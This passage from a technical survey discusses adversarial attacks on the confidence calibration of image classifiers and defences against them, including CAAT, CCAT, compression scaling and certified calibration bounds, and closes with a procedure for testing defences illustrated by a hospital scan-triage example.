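Before any attack, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident, as the theory predicts. The spans are well below the maximum entropies of 2.30 nats for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand, but they are far from zero. A model's accuracy under label attacks is a poor predictor of its span. For example, C14 resists label attacks better than C2, but its span is almost three times as wide.

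A narrow span doesn't guarantee useful confidence either. C2's accuracy is 85.7% and its signed error is 0.39, so its average confidence is about 0.47. A hospital with a threshold of 0.90 would send most of its scans to a doctor even without an attack. In the extreme case, a model that always returns the uniform distribution has a span of zero.

The classifier experiments include no undefended model, so they can't show how much adversarial training narrowed the span. The journal version, published online in October 2025, makes that comparison for segmentation. The mean span was 0.25 for an adversarially trained model and 2.64 for an ordinary one, out of a possible 3.04. The two models also have different architectures, which may account for part of the difference.

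The researchers also attacked unfamiliar images to make them look familiar. They mixed 800 images from CIFAR-100 classes that the models had never seen with 8,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For five of the six models tested, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by entropy fell from about 0.82 or 0.83 to between 0.64 and 0.68. For C14, the model with the widest span, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means the detector tended to rate the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the ordinary ones.

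### Why robust models can still lose their confidence

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks. This is compatible with a narrower span, because a small movement can still do damage, especially in a model that is unsure to begin with. Emde and colleagues measured both kinds of model under the same label-preserving attacks. Their calibration error is a variant of the ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions:

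| Training and data | No attack | Confidence down | Confidence up | Loss on the true label up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.052 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.119 | 0.235 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet (2/255) | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.237 | 0.472 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet (2/255) | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The last attack resembles maximum miscalibration, because raising the loss on the true label without changing the answer lowers confidence in right answers and tends to raise it in wrong ones.

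On both datasets, the attacks that lower confidence add much less calibration error to the adversarially trained model than to the standard one. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model still ends up with the larger error because its error was already 0.207 before the attack. On ImageNet, adversarial training is clearly the better choice under attack. The overconfidence attack improves the adversarially trained models' calibration because it counteracts their natural underconfidence. It lowers their error on ImageNet to 0.009.

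For a system with a fixed threshold, the distance between the model's usual confidence and the threshold matters more than the width of the span. If a robust model typically gives a confidence of 0.92 and the threshold is 0.90, an attack needs to lower it by only 0.02.

### Training on attacks against confidence

A natural defence is to train the model on the attacks one expects. Wei and colleagues judged their training methods by accuracy under attack, but the following defences are meant to protect the model's confidence.

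Obadinma and colleagues propose Calibration Attack Adversarial Training (CAAT). For each batch of training images, it runs their white-box calibration attacks and trains the model only on the results, both underconfident and overconfident. The next table shows how a ResNet-50 trained this way compares with other defences under the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. The first three columns of numbers are for CIFAR-100, and the last two give the ECE after the attack on photographs of objects and on traffic signs:

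| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | After, Caltech-101 | After, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Spline recalibration | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| CAAT | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
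| AAA (post-processing) | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression Scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

CAAT works better than no defence, but ordinary adversarial training works better than CAAT on all three datasets, even though it does not train on attacks that target confidence. CAAT does reduce accuracy less on CIFAR-100. It may be the weaker defence because it trains on the white-box attacks, which were less effective than the black-box ones on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB.

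The researchers also tested three of the leaderboard's strongest CIFAR-100 models. After the attack, their ECE was between 0.21 and 0.25, about as low as that of the best defences in the table. But their ECE was already between 0.137 and 0.190 before the attack, and even the most accurate of the three classified only 69% of clean images correctly.

The Underconfidence Adversarial Training of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, which uses their class-pair and ConfSmooth attacks, gave the highest robustness on CIFAR-10 against every underconfidence attack they tried. Against ordinary label attacks, it roughly matched or beat adversarial training with half the gradient steps. This makes sense because underconfidence attacks push the output towards a tie, which moves the input towards the boundary between two classes. Training the model to be confident in the right answer there pushes the boundary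 away, which also protects the label. Overconfidence attacks move inputs in the other direction, so this explanation doesn't imply that the training protects against them.

Cheng and colleagues take a similar approach in Inverse Adversarial Training, which adds correctly classified but underconfident images to the training data. They found it effective against underconfidence attacks and also combined it with ordinary adversarial training.

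### Teaching the model to become unsure

The opposite approach is to let the model lose confidence under attack and refuse to answer. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, observe that ordinary adversarial training demands a confident, correct answer everywhere within the budget. Just outside it, the model has no sensible way to continue that pattern, and attacks succeed again. Their method, CCAT, teaches the model to drift towards the uniform distribution as the perturbation grows:

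1. Take half of each batch and perturb every image to maximise the probability of its most likely wrong class.
2. Measure how much of the budget the perturbation uses, and compute λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. Train the model on the perturbed image with the target q = λ · y + (1 − λ) · u, where y is the one-hot true label and u the uniform distribution.
4. Train on the other half of the batch as usual, with clean images and one-hot labels.
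5. In use, reject every input whose confidence is below a threshold.

The target moves quickly towards uniform as the perturbation grows. For a benign scan and three classes, a perturbation that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target of (0.57, 0.22, 0.22). At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost uniform.

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They then measured the error rate among the inputs an attacker can get past the threshold. The models trained only on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03, so the last two columns show attacks they had not seen. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers:

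| Training and data | Clean error, no rejection | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | ℓ₂, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, SVHN | 3.4% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| CCAT, SVHN | 2.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CCAT, CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT keeps more of the clean accuracy than adversarial training and does far better against the ℓ₂ attack, which it did not train on. On CIFAR-10, however, it does slightly worse against the attack it trained on and hardly better when that attack's budget doubles. The researchers also optimised random noise for high confidence. The CIFAR-10 CCAT model accepted none of it, whereas the adversarially trained model accepted 75%.

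A later attack showed that these results were too favourable. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) also attacks CCAT by seeking confident wrong answers, but tries a range of step sizes. The measure here is robustness with rejection, so higher is better for the defender:

| Data | Seen attacks, original test | Seen, stronger attack | Unseen attacks, original test | Unseen, stronger attack |
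|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

CCAT's main selling point was its protection against unseen attacks, but most of that protection disappeared when it was retested on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The original test had already used 1,000 steps and ten random restarts, so its flaw was the attack's step size.

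CCAT also makes it easier for an attacker to flood doctors with rejected scans, because it trains the model to become unsure under small perturbations. The error rate doesn't measure this. It counts only accepted inputs, so it leaves out correct diagnoses that an attacker pushes below the threshold. The defence therefore suits systems where a wrong answer is much worse than a refusal and where someone can handle many refusals.

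### Rescaling the confidence afterwards

Recalibration corrects a network's probabilities without changing the network. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the logits by a constant T, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on clean validation data. In the defence table above, this lowered the clean ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.052 to 0.034, but the ECE under attack was 0.643, slightly worse than with no correction.

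No single temperature T can be correct for both clean and attacked images, because T is fitted to the average clean image and the attack changes the relation between confidence and correctness. On clean images, an output near 0.50 usually means the model may well be wrong, but under an underconfidence attack the same output may belong to an easy image that the model classifies correctly. Changing T also cannot break an exact tie.

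Compression Scaling, also from Obadinma and colleagues, assumes that the model is accurate and that low confidence is therefore suspicious. It divides the range of confidence into bins and maps each bin b to a narrower bin b′ with higher values:

new confidence = min(b′) + (p_c − min(b)) / range(b) · range(b′)

Suppose the method maps confidences of 0.40–0.60 to 0.80–0.90. If an attacker has pushed the confidence for a scan down to 0.45, the method raises it to 0.80 + (0.05/0.20) × 0.10 = 0.825. It does this by finding a separate temperature for each input, so the label stays the same.

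The compression defence had the lowest ECE under attack in five of the six combinations of network and data. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE from 0.606 to 0.218. But a lower ECE is weak evidence that users can trust the new confidence scores. A model that is right 88% of the time would have an ECE of zero if it reported 0.88 for every answer, but those scores wouldn't help users find the errors. If the new bins keep their order, compression also preserves the ranking of the answers, so an attack that has placed the wrong answers above the right ones keeps its full effect on a system that accepts the most confident answers.

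Compression also magnifies tiny differences. If two classes have probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, their logits differ by 0.02, and the method has to multiply the logits by about 110 to reach a confidence of 0.90. It scales the logits in the same way for an ambiguous scan that was not attacked.

### What a certificate can guarantee

All these results depend on the attacks someone happened to try. Certification instead derives a limit that holds for every perturbation within a given size. Emde and colleagues extend it from single predictions to calibration, using Gaussian smoothing. The smoothed model adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and averages the outputs. Moving the image slightly barely changes the overall collection of noisy copies, so the average can't change much either. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker can move the image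 by an ℓ₂ distance R, a smoothed confidence z stays between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With z = 0.90 and σ = 0.25, the interval is 0.86 to 0.93 for R = 0.05, but 0.61 to 0.99 for R = 0.25. A certificate may therefore guarantee the label and still allow the confidence to cross a threshold of 0.90.

The first guarantee concerns the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Since the label is fixed, the score is worst when every right answer has its lowest permitted confidence and every wrong answer has its highest. Suppose a certificate limits each change in confidence to 0.10 for the ten predictions from the first section, five at 0.92 with four right and five at 0.70 with three right. Their Brier score is 0.212 without an attack and can't exceed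 0.289 with one.

The worst case is harder to find for the ECE than for the Brier score, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose an attacker can give one right answer any confidence from 0.72 to 0.85 and one wrong answer any confidence from 0.60 to 0.78, and the bins are 0.1 wide. The Brier score is worst when the right answer has confidence 0.72 and the wrong one 0.78. Both fall in the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.50, so the ECE is 0.25. Raising the right answer's confidence to 0.80 puts the two in separate bins and increases the ECE to (0.20 + 0.78)/2 = 0.49.

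Emde and colleagues therefore search over the bins as well as the confidences. For N predictions and M bins, let aₙₘ be 1 if prediction n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, and let cₙ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The problem is

maximise (1/N) Σₘ |Σₙ aₙₘ (cₙ − zₙₘ)|

Each prediction goes into exactly one bin, and its confidence zₙₘ must lie within both the certificate's limits and the bin. This is a mixed-integer programme, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous values. The researchers solve it approximately with ADMM, an algorithm that alternates between parts of the problem. ADMM found calibration errors up to about 0.2 larger than those found by gradient ascent on a smooth version of the ECE.

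Only the Brier result is a strict upper limit, provided the limits on each confidence are valid. The ECE figure may be too low, because an approximate search can miss the true maximum. It may also be higher than any attacker can achieve, because a real perturbation that produces the combination of confidences behind it may not exist. The researchers therefore call it an approximate certificate.

These are the approximate worst-case ECEs on CIFAR-10, for models within three points of the best certified accuracy at each radius. The last row shows the better of two training methods described below:

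| | R = 0.05 | R = 0.20 | R = 0.50 | R = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| ECE, adversarial training | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
| ECE, calibration training | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.413 | 0.471 |

A radius of 0.05 is tiny, since a change of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by less than a quarter of a colour step. At 0.50, the worst case is already so bad that it is of little use to an operator. The calculation also leaves out the least stable inputs, because it covers only predictions whose label the method can certify at that radius.

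Smoothing takes the most time because it uses 100,000 noisy copies per image in these experiments. The researchers evaluated 500 ImageNet images. The solver adds only minutes.

The training methods in the last row, called adversarial calibration training, fine-tune a smoothed model for ten epochs. They perturb each batch to worsen either its Brier score or its approximate worst-case ECE, then train on the result with ordinary cross-entropy. The ECE version takes 3.4% longer than standard adversarial training of smoothed models on CIFAR-10. It helps most at large radii, and on ImageNet it helped by only one or two percentage points.

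### A test procedure

The failures above suggest how to test a defence:

1. Fix the budget and its norm, the attacker's access, and the threshold at which the system accepts an answer.
2. Attack every input in both directions, once to lower the confidence and once to raise it, rejecting any step that changes the label. Run a separate attack that tries to change the label.
3. Use several targets. To lower confidence, try the uniform distribution and a near tie between the top two classes. To raise it, use a one-hot target on the predicted class. To change the label, try each likely rival, and also push the output away from the clean prediction.
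4. Try forward and reverse KL wherever the target has no zeros, because they favour different outputs and lose their gradients in different places.
5. Start from several random points as well as the original input, and vary the step size. For each input, keep the lowest confidence found if the answer is right and the highest if it is wrong.
6. Adapt the attack to the defence. It should act on the final score that the system compares with its threshold, after any smoothing, rescaling or rejection rule.
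7. Report label changes, average confidence on right answers, average confidence on wrong answers and ECE as separate figures, together with what the system accepts.

The fifth step, taking the worst case for each image over all runs, can change how robust a defence appears. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT produced an error rate of 23.6%, but the worst case over 84 runs of seven attacks was 39.1%. For the adversarially trained model, a single run produced 52.1%, close to the worst case of 56.0%. The best single run against CCAT started from the original image. That starting point is useless for attacks on the clean prediction, so a test needs some runs that start from the original image and some that start elsewhere.

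The sixth step matters most when a defence looks unusually good. One RobustBench model, C10, had a span of only 0.149, less than half that of the next best. Its design is known to hide useful gradients, and the attack that lowered its accuracy most used perturbations made on another model. Ledda and colleagues therefore marked its span as unreliable. When a model's gradients aren't useful, the tester should add perturbations made on other models and attacks that only query the model.

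The last step guards against a reassuring average. Suppose the hospital's model diagnoses 100 scans, and the hospital accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.90. Sixty scans have a confidence of 0.95, of which 58 are right, and forty have 0.80, of which 32 are right. One attacker lowers the first sixty to 0.89. Another lowers fifty of the 58 right answers to 0.85 and raises the eight wrong answers in the second group to 0.95. With bins of width 0.1, the results are:

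| Measure | No attack | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Labels changed | – | 0 | 0 |
| Average confidence, right answers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average confidence, wrong answers | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.230 |
| Scans accepted | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The first attacker sends every scan to a doctor, but the ECE rises by less than 0.04. The second gets all ten wrong diagnoses accepted, and the doctors review 82 scans, all of which the model had diagnosed correctly.
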